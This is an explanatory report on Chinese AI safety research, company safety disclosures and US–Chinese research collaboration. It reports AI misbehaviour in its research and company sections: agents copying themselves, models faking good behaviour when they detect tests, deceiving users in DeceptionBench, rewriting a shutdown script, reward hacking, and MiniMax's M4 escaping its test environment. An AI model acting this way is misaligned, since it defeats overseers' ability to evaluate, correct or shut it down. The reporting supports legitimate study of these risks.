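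The researchers explain this with a theory that treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. When further training makes the model lose some of what it learned, the loss from each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pre-training text is a thousand times as large as the set of good examples, the good behaviour should weaken about a thousand times as much as what the model learned in pre-training. The exact ratio depends on simplifying assumptions, and the experiments used models far smaller than today's best. If the theory holds for larger models, it matters especially for open-weight developers, who cannot stop users from training their models further.

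### Fudan and tests that models can recognise

Fudan University's natural language processing group studies subjects including watermarks for AI-written text, the safety of models that use software tools, and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). Other Fudan researchers test whether models can do things that would make them hard to control. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that agents built on an open model from Meta had made working copies of themselves in 50% of trials, and agents built on one from Alibaba in 90%. Chinese researchers have since published work on measuring this risk, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

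Fan, Zhang and colleagues, also at Fudan, ran routine safety tests on a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They found that the model occasionally wrote that it was probably being tested, and then behaved more safely. If this is common, a good score may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

*Evaluation Faking* (2025), the paper that followed, compares many models on standard safety tests. The researchers read the models' written reasoning for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its answers because of it. In the first version of the paper, reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models. Going from 32 billion to 671 billion parameters increased faking by more than 30% in some cases, while small models hardly faked at all. Giving a model a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised its safety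 score by 19%.

These numbers depend on what the models wrote down. The method would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it, and a model might mention a test without changing its answer. The trend with size is still worrying because it suggests that safety tests will become less reliable as models improve. American and British researchers have reached similar conclusions, so Chinese and Western evaluators could usefully compare results on this problem.

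### The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing institute

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' prominence depends heavily on the choice of database. It ranks third in ETO's count, but at most one of the eleven key groups on Concordia AI's 2024 list belonged to it. The Academy has many institutes, and its safety papers may be spread among too many supervisors for any one of them to reach the required three papers. Many of the papers may also concern smaller models or subjects such as image recognition, which ETO counts and Concordia AI leaves out.

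Zeng Yi, a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, usually known as the Beijing AI Safety Institute. It is a different body from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the national institutes. In 2026 the Beijing institute released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent program that had suddenly become popular in China. *AI Safety in China #26* lists it alongside a five-layer security framework for the same program from Tsinghua and the company Ant Group. Researchers at two other universities worked with a state institute to find and repair one of the program's flaws. At least three teams responded quickly to the new product, and little of their work would appear in a count of conference papers.

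### Strong and thin subjects

Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's 2024 report, which also describes Chinese work on robustness as strong. Agents have since become a major concern. Labenz heard about them everywhere in July 2026, usually with the explanation that AI systems used to answer questions and now take actions. TC260, one of China's main standards bodies, has published a 90-page study of the risks from agents, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

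Chinese researchers also do a lot of work on robots. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) shows that models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements can fail when the images or text are disturbed. Six months later the same group published a partial remedy, *STRONG-VLA* (2026), which trains the model first to cope with disturbed inputs and then to do its tasks. The model keeps much of the resistance it gained in the first stage.

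Evaluation is another active area. For *DeceptionBench* (2025), Huang, Sun and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios in economics, health care, education, social life and entertainment, producing more than 1,000 test samples. They tested whether models lie for their own benefit or to please the user. Each model faced neutral conditions, then the promise of a reward, then pressure, and some conversations ran over several turns. Rewards and pressure made deception worse. The scenarios are invented, though, and *Evaluation Faking* gives reason to wonder whether models behave the same way when the stakes are real.

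Tests for misuse have become more specialised. *AI Safety in China #24* covers new benchmarks for offensive cyber skills and a state-affiliated think tank's finding that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against such misuse. In biology, Chinese researchers have worked on making protein-design models safer. At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a presentation of unpublished work on confining dangerous abilities to particular parts of a model, which an operator could then switch off or remove when running it.

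Interpretability was the main weakness in 2024. Concordia AI found few Chinese papers that explained how large models work, but part of the gap arose because its database excludes smaller models, which much interpretability research uses. Chinese interpretability research has grown since. Two papers from March 2026 concern the difference between a model that behaves well and one that has good reasons for doing so. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* starts from the concern that alignment training changes a model's outward behaviour but leaves its internal representations unaligned. *SafeSeek* tries to locate the components responsible for safe or unsafe behaviour with a method that works across different cases, because earlier methods relied on case-specific rules of thumb.

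Chinese researchers also study the long-term control of AI that surpasses human abilities, but this work has less official support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) mentions Chinese papers on "superalignment", the usual name for this problem. The think tank that tested coding models accepts that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers such a loss unlikely in the near term.

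Labenz found almost no work on giving a model a good character instead of a set of rules to obey, an approach that interests some American developers. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base such a character on Confucian thought. One professor replied that today's researchers are engineers and that their generation may know less traditional philosophy than any before it.

### Safety research without independent non-profits

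Universities host 20 of the 28 key groups in Concordia AI's 2026 report. Chinese AI research as a whole is structured similarly. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article on an index of AI papers of all kinds, describes universities and public institutes as the backbone of research in mainland China, and company research as more widespread in the United States.

The larger difference is in the non-profit sector. In the United States, a few donors paid for AI safety research when most academics considered it eccentric, and independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research now do some of the field's best-known work. China has almost nothing comparable. Concordia AI is independent of the government, but it is a social enterprise, and much of its work is on policy and tracking other people's research.

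Law and money help explain this. Chinese non-profits need official approval, and Labenz found that they mostly provide conventional social services. To support a group in Beijing, a foreign foundation must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the problem for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks independent safety researchers have "basically no money", EconoTimes reports. Donors in China gave about 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but the available figures do not show how much, if any, went to AI safety. Companies gave more than three-quarters of all Chinese donations that year, and they may be less willing than a wealthy individual to fund an unpopular idea.

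The need for degrees, promotions and grants pushes university researchers towards subjects that reviewers already accept. Labenz asked a professor with many safety papers whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, as people in San Francisco do over lunch. The professor was surprised that Americans did. The professor's colleagues also avoided *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to build superhuman AI, because they found it too political. Such caution may keep Chinese researchers away from speculative questions, including a few important ones.

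University careers also give researchers a strong reason to publish. American non-profits and companies put many of their results in blog posts or keep them private, so a comparison based on papers probably overstates the size of the Chinese field relative to the American one. The Tsinghua hub may be an early sign of change if its funding is philanthropic, but its researchers still work inside a university.

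### Does quality lag behind quantity?

Critics often say that Chinese scientific institutions reward the number of papers more than their quality. If that were true in AI safety, the rise from 6 papers a month to 57 would mean much less than it appears to.

Citations give the claim limited support. In ETO's broad count, Chinese safety papers are in the most-cited tenth about as often as American ones, but Tsinghua's papers in that group average less than half as many citations as Carnegie Mellon's. Chinese researchers therefore seem to write fewer of the very highly cited papers. ETO's figures end in 2024 and cover much more than frontier safety, so the balance may be different for the newest work.

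In 2024, Concordia AI tried to judge quality by the records of senior researchers. In eight of the eleven key groups, at least one senior safety author had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Five groups had both. This shows that capable researchers had taken up the subject, but they may have earned this recognition years earlier in other fields, such as image recognition. Concordia AI calls the measures incomplete and slow to change.

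Acceptance by reviewers is more direct evidence. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a paper on alignment itself, won its award at a conference where Chinese authors compete with everyone else. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best safety papers of 2023, although that team worked in the United States. Stanford's figures for 2025, which put China ahead of the United States in accepted papers on responsible AI, are too doubtful to add much.

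Other researchers also reuse Chinese work. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested WildGuard, its tool for spotting harmful requests and answers, partly on two datasets from Peking University. Datasets and tests are easy to adopt because researchers can use them without accepting the theory behind them, so they may spread more widely than citations to the theoretical papers suggest.

A better criticism is that Chinese researchers often follow an agenda that others have set. Labenz matched nearly every Chinese paper in a sample to similar Western work, from tests for deception to the search for safety circuits. But Labenz chose the sample partly to show the resemblance and judged several papers by their titles and abstracts. The Fudan work on self-replication appeared at about the same time as its American counterparts, and researchers who study the same kind of model often run into the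 same problems. Following a Western agenda can also be useful. If a Chinese team repeats an American test on Chinese models and gets the same result, both countries have more reason to trust it.

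## What Chinese AI companies publish about safety

University research makes people safer only if companies use it in the models they release. Outsiders can look for signs of this in companies' published test results, policies on dangerous abilities, and accounts of how they trained or restricted a particular model. Research papers are weaker evidence, because a company can publish a method without applying it to a product.

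### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), ByteDance and Tencent. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match results to only 31 of the models, nine of which had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

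The record looks much better when counted by company. In July 2026, Labenz reported for The Cognitive Revolution that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. The two figures are compatible because a company counts as one of the five even if it publishes results for one flagship model and none for a hundred others. Many of the 857 models are probably minor variants that few people would expect a company to test separately. Publishing results late is harder to excuse, at least for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

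Companies may also test models without telling the public. Labenz learned that Chinese developers talk to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, every week and sometimes every day, so officials may see results that outsiders do not. American companies keep a lot of safety work internal too. A company that published no results may therefore still have run tests. When a company does publish a result, readers can rarely tell whether a bad score would have delayed the launch.

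The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese companies with Western ones. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, mostly on public documents, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly. The institute, an American non-profit that has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, also sent out a survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek were among four companies that did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above a C+. DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

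### DeepSeek's outside evaluation

DeepSeek has become more open since it received that F. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing V3.2, a model only slightly behind the best American ones, apparently without testing its safety first. DeepSeek has since commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of a later model. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, the extra safeguards that an operator puts around a model.

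V4 Pro was less capable of serious harm than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was also much safer than its predecessor, but deliberate attacks on its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

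In the most alarming result, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. But Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this standard test as a test, as in the Fudan experiments, so the 40% may not predict its behaviour in real use well.

The evaluation came out on 26 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name. By then, DeepSeek had already released a newer model, V4.1-Flash. SemiAnalysis would presumably count the evaluation as published but not as available at launch.

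DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A coding agent might look up the answers to a test instead of solving the problems. Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking in October 2026. V4 Pro had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

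Moonshot has published unusually precise figures on a safety measure, but its model Kimi K3 had few defences against criminal use. When the British and American government institutes tested the model in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and other offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

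To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It gave the model the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Moonshot ran the same test on a version trained without the cuts. The other two scores in the table come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

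| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

If Moonshot had not removed the data, the score would have risen by about 57 points from one version to the next. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the skill evidently comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

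The method has the advantage of being harder to reverse than refusal training. The Peking University work on fragile alignment suggests that a little extra training can undo refusals, but a user who wants missing knowledge back has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open-weight models that push the limits of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company considers its K3.1 Pro model acceptable because closed models that have been public for at least three months are still better at hacking. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

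This limit is weak because it rises whenever an American company releases a stronger closed model. It also treats two models with the same ability as equally dangerous, although Moonshot cannot cut off an attacker who runs K3.1 Pro on their own computers.

### Staged and restricted releases

Some Chinese developers now hold back part of a model or release it gradually. Widening access in stages gives a company time to find problems before it publishes the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, according to Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) had already noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risk, though the reviewers still found gaps in such disclosures from both Z.ai and Western companies.

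MiniMax, another Chinese company, has gone further with its new model M4 by restricting some abilities in the public version and reserving them for a limited set of research institutions in China, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In MiniMax's tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weaknesses. It also combined several software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, which MiniMax then strengthened.

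The government seems to want a similar arrangement. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, stronger models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. This policy would reduce the danger that Chinese open models pose to other countries, but it would also prevent foreign researchers from testing the models that most need testing.

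ByteDance's new safety department is harder to interpret. It ranks alongside the company's largest divisions, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and its head previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data. Such a department could filter out dangerous material, as Moonshot did, or spend nearly all its time making models more capable.

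### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is a website that plots AI models' capability against their safety. In chemistry, a model gets a high capability score if it knows a great deal about making toxins, and a high safety score if it refuses to share that knowledge. A Risk Index combines the two scores, so capable models with weak safeguards rank as the most worrying.

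The first edition, from 2025, covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest Risk Index rose over one year in all four areas, from a 17% increase in chemistry to a 50% increase in loss of control. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, the cyberattack index rose early and then fell. By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety scores for loss of control had stalled.

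On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0, which includes manipulation as a fifth area. Risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed an important threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes in the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both capability and safety in this edition. Labenz thinks most of the reported gap between American and Chinese models would disappear without these two companies. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American non-profit, found a similar order when he tested how easily attackers can get round models' safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese models. In his tests, leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic narrows the gap, but Chinese models still come last.

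Concordia AI publishes these unflattering comparisons in both Chinese and English, apparently without trouble from the authorities. It now takes money from DeepSeek, one of the companies it ranks. An advance fee with no conditions reduces the conflict of interest, but a group that wants more such work still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute that invited companies to enter its 2026 safety tests, published detailed results from an earlier round. CAICT had tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

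*AI Safety in China #24* gives the figures behind these ratings. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

These are severe results for a state institute to publish about leading national companies. But CAICT did not name most of them, as ChinAI points out, so a programmer choosing a model may not be able to tell which to avoid. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also spares them public pressure to fix the problems CAICT finds.

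The focus of CAICT's safety tests has changed from one round to the next. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. An update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. All fifteen models tested had hallucination rates above 10%. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded at the time that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew the criticism after finding the tests of coding models. Everyday faults remain a priority. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a new state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and hallucinations.

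### Company commitments and missing risk frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance under CAICT. The commitments closely follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. A version with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation appeared at the World AI Conference in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek's absence conspicuous but does not explain it.

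The Seoul commitments required each company to publish a framework explaining which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments. The twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

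Labenz suspects that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and think it would be presumptuous to publish their own. If so, that attitude may be changing. Around the beginning of December 2026, DeepSeek, which did not join the 2025 commitments, published a policy on how it will assess and reduce the dangers of increasingly powerful models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced ones. The Chinese companies at Seoul had promised documents of this kind. Ma reports DeepSeek's policy as part of a wider trend.

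A company may not keep to its framework. Labenz notes that Anthropic has dropped firm promises from its own policy about what it would do if its models reached certain levels of danger.

### Political content control

The China Media Project accuses China of passing off information control as safety. It bases this charge on the standard that CSET translated, which took effect in November 2025. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values." It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 commitments contributed to the standard.

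The China Media Project also asked the models in English for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and instead described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. The answer from Alibaba's model included some programmes, along with official ones. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model generated an answer denying that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process".

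CAICT's own work partly supports the charge. In its November 2025 report, CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. When CAICT and the company Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, they found sensitive subjects in 6% of cases and called this a new kind of "content security risk".

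Political censorship describes Chinese AI regulation better than it describes the companies' recent safety work. That work includes removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro and testing whether a DeepSeek model resists shutdown or can help someone interpret DNA sequences, neither of which has to do with political speech. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also deals with misuse and loss of control. The same techniques can serve both censorship and safety, since a company that can train a model to avoid questions about Taiwan can use similar training for questions about nerve agents.

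Some officials have also raised these dangers. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In September 2026, the CAC, which enforces the rules on political content, drew attention to loss of control and biological risks.

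Chinese law still treats the two kinds of safety very differently. A company must meet the CAC's content standards before it can legally launch a model. But according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, cited by ChinAI, China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. A Chinese company that skipped tests for hacking or biological weapons would therefore probably not break any rule, as long as its model met the content standards.

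## How often Chinese and Western researchers write papers together

American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers with each other than with researchers in any other country, but these joint papers are a small share of either country's papers. Most of the evidence covers AI research in general, because few analysts have looked at safety papers separately.

### 141 papers at one conference

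In a January 2026 WIRED article, *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Will Knight counted papers at the NeurIPS conference with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. Knight found 134 among the 4,497 papers accepted in 2024 and 141 among the 5,290 accepted in 2025. Their share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%, because the total number of accepted papers grew by 18%. The count covers every subject at the conference, not just safety.

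Knight downloaded the papers and had Codex, OpenAI's programming model, write a script that searched each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions. Knight then checked as many of the results as possible by hand. This kind of search misses institutions that aren't on its list or that authors spell in an unusual way, so it may well undercount joint papers. It can also overcount them. For example, a paper by staff at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and students at Peking University might count as joint even if none of them worked in the United States.

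The NeurIPS fact sheet confirms the total of 5,290 papers, but nobody seems to have repeated the count of 141 joint papers. Even if that count is right, it means little unless we know how many papers each country had at the conference. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. Both numbers are far larger than the total number of papers, so they must be counts of authors. China has 46% of the authors from the eight countries listed, and the United States has 35%. If papers were divided the same way, about 2,400 would be Chinese and 1,800 American. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) also found that China had become the largest contributor to NeurIPS.

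By these estimates, the 141 joint papers make up about 6% of China's papers at the conference and 8% of America's. Both shares are more than twice the joint papers' 2.7% share of all papers at the conference.

Chance is a poor baseline for how many joint papers to expect, because most researchers write with people in their own laboratory. If 45% of papers have a Chinese author, 34% have an American one, and the two are independent, then about 15% should have both. That is roughly 820 papers, nearly six times the real number. The same calculation would also predict too many joint papers between France and Germany, or even between two universities in the same city.

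### One set of papers, two trends

Percentages can also mislead when the two countries' publication output grows at different rates. Suppose the United States and China each publish 1,000 papers, 100 of them jointly. Some years later, they publish 150 joint papers, but the United States publishes 1,200 papers in all and China publishes 2,000. The joint share has risen from 10% to 12.5% for the United States and fallen from 10% to 7.5% for China.

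Something similar has happened in AI. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers nearly 500,000 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. A growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017. Whether the two countries seem to be growing closer therefore depends on which country's papers are used to calculate the share.

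China's falling share of papers with foreign co-authors probably has more to do with the growth of its own research than with political tension. A country that trains many more scientists will publish more papers without foreign help, even if nobody discourages collaboration. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that more than 70% of AI papers with a Chinese author had no foreign partner, and attributed China's growth mainly to its own efforts. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes a similar point about science as a whole. From 2018 to 2022, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 subject categories examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If restrictions on sensitive technology had been the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology.

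The total number of joint US–Chinese AI papers kept growing, rising by about 3% from 2020 to 2021 according to ETO, while Japanese government analysts recorded a 5% fall in joint papers across all fields that year. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses ETO data, reports that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade. *AI entanglements*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a database with 64,325 such papers for 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as for the United States and Britain. The two counts cover different years and may use different definitions of AI, but both put the United States and China ahead of any other pair of countries.

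### Comparing the real network with a random one

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses a better baseline. It takes 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex and builds a network of countries for each year. The weight of the link between two countries is the number of papers their researchers wrote together. Papers by authors in a single country create no links, so the calculation covers only how a country divides its foreign collaboration among possible partners, and researchers' tendency to write with people in their own country no longer distorts the comparison.

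A first step is to divide the number of joint papers by each country's total international collaborations. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, and Tunisia wrote 52. But France accounted for nearly 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations, compared with about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

Gallo and colleagues went further and compared the real network with a null model, which is a randomised version of it. Their model preserves two facts about each country, the number of countries it works with and its total number of joint papers. Everything else is left to chance. To do this, they looked for the probability distribution P over all possible networks W that has the greatest entropy:

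S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W)

Entropy measures uncertainty. Choosing the distribution with the most entropy, while requiring each country's two totals to match the real ones on average, builds in as few other assumptions as possible. The researchers drew 500 random networks for each year and calculated how far each real link differed from its random counterparts:

z = (w − E[w]) / σ[w]

Here w is the real number of joint papers, E[w] is the average number in the random networks, and σ[w] is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies across the random networks. A positive z-score means two countries write more papers together than the model predicts, and a negative score means fewer. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

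By this standard, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries on several continents. China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or places with long-standing connections to it, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. They have published more papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number kept increasing, but the model predicted a larger number and a faster increase. The same was true of how often they cited each other.

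The number of joint papers can easily rise while the score falls. Suppose two countries write 500 papers together in a year when the model predicts 700, and 1,000 in a later year when it predicts 2,000. The number has doubled, but their share of the predicted level has fallen from about 70% to 50%.

### How much the z-scores can show

The missing tie between the United States and China is weaker evidence of estrangement than it seems. In the model's random networks, each additional joint paper multiplies the probability of a link by the same factor. If that factor is 0.999, the expected number of joint papers and the standard deviation are both about 1,000. When the expected number is this large, the z-score is roughly the actual number of joint papers divided by the expected number, minus one. A pair with half the expected number has a z-score of about −0.5, and a pair with no joint papers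 has one of about −1.

A large pair therefore needs about three times as many joint papers as the model predicts to score 2. The United States and China could hardly reach that level, since each is already the other's biggest partner. The rule also helps explain why Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with one another, even though few people would say their scientists avoid working together.

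The downward trend is stronger evidence because the model's wide variation does not produce it. When Gallo and colleagues reran the analysis without the variation caused by countries' totals changing between random networks, the gap between the United States and China became more pronounced. They also tried a method that repeatedly swaps partners between real links, which keeps every country's total the same, and it supported their main findings.

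The model doesn't include distance, language or time zones. These probably reduce US–Chinese collaboration, but they haven't changed since 2000, so they can't easily explain why the gap has widened. The timing also fits poorly with a political explanation, because the two countries had been diverging since the 2000s and the US Justice Department only started its China Initiative, which investigated researchers with Chinese links, in 2018. In this model, the largest producers of AI research have mostly drifted apart from one another, including pairs with friendly governments. Some of the US–Chinese gap may therefore come from a general trend of big countries taking on many new, smaller partners.

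### Countries that work with both sides

Gallo and colleagues also studied how the 30 most productive countries' ties with the United States and China changed between 2000 and 2021. They smoothed out short-term changes in the z-scores for joint papers and for citations, then grouped countries by the direction of the trend. A country "converges" with another if both scores rise.

| Trend from 2000 to 2021, all AI research | Countries |
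|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

The grouping shows how a country's ties are changing, not how strong they are. India, for example, has moved away from the United States but still has a significant tie to it. Some countries also change groups when the null model changes. Australia converges with both powers in the version that corrects for variation, and Russia moves away from the United States in that version but not in the main one.

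Countries that work with both China and the United States could help ideas pass between them. Chinese researchers who find it hard to work with an American laboratory may still have a co-author in Toronto who works with one. But national figures cannot show whether such co-authors exist. If one group in Toronto wrote only with Americans and another only with Chinese researchers, the figures would still show Canada working with both countries.

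### Europe's Chinese co-authors

The trend for Britain is surprising because British researchers often write papers with colleagues in China. MERICS found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both China and Europe, counting the European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland as Europe. About 47% had British authors and 12% had German ones. The share of Britain's AI papers with Chinese co-authors rose from 11% in 2017 to 21% in 2021.

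The number of papers Britain writes with China can rise even as the null model shows the two moving apart, because China's foreign collaboration grew so quickly that the model predicted a steeper rise. The two studies also differ in that MERICS includes Hong Kong in China, whereas Gallo and colleagues count it separately. Papers with Hong Kong universities therefore add to Britain's total with China only in the MERICS figures.

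The relationship matters much more to Britain than to China. About 3% of China's English-language AI papers over the same five years had British co-authors. For Europe as a whole, joint papers with China rose from about 5% to 10% of European output, and from 6% to 8% of Chinese output. The joint share of all Chinese AI papers is lower, because about 80% of China's AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, and most of those have no foreign authors.

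A few institutions produce much of the joint research. The Technical University of Munich had 1,348 papers with Chinese co-authors, more than twice as many as any other German institution. Of the 527 German institutions with any such papers, 370 had fewer than ten. One person MERICS interviewed said individuals and research groups drive these collaborations, not agreements between universities. MERICS thinks many of the authors at European institutions are Chinese citizens who came to study or do research. In those cases, a joint paper may show that a young scientist has kept in touch with a former professor.

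About half of the papers name a source of funding, and 80% of those received Chinese funding. MERICS linked 16,386 papers to Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties with. These links worry European governments, although a paper written with a military-linked university may be about medical imaging. The figures don't separate safety research from other topics, and computer vision is one of the most common.

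### Since 2021

The null-model study and several of the other datasets end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and before most research on the safety of large language models. A longer study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in the journal *Science and Public Policy* uses 1.4 million AI papers from the Web of Science and covers 2000 to 2025. It divides the period into four phases:

| Years | Phase |
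|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | A Western-led network with one centre |
| 2010–2016 | China's rise and a network with two centres |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration despite political strain |
| 2022–2025 | "Strategic bifurcation", or a split into rival networks |

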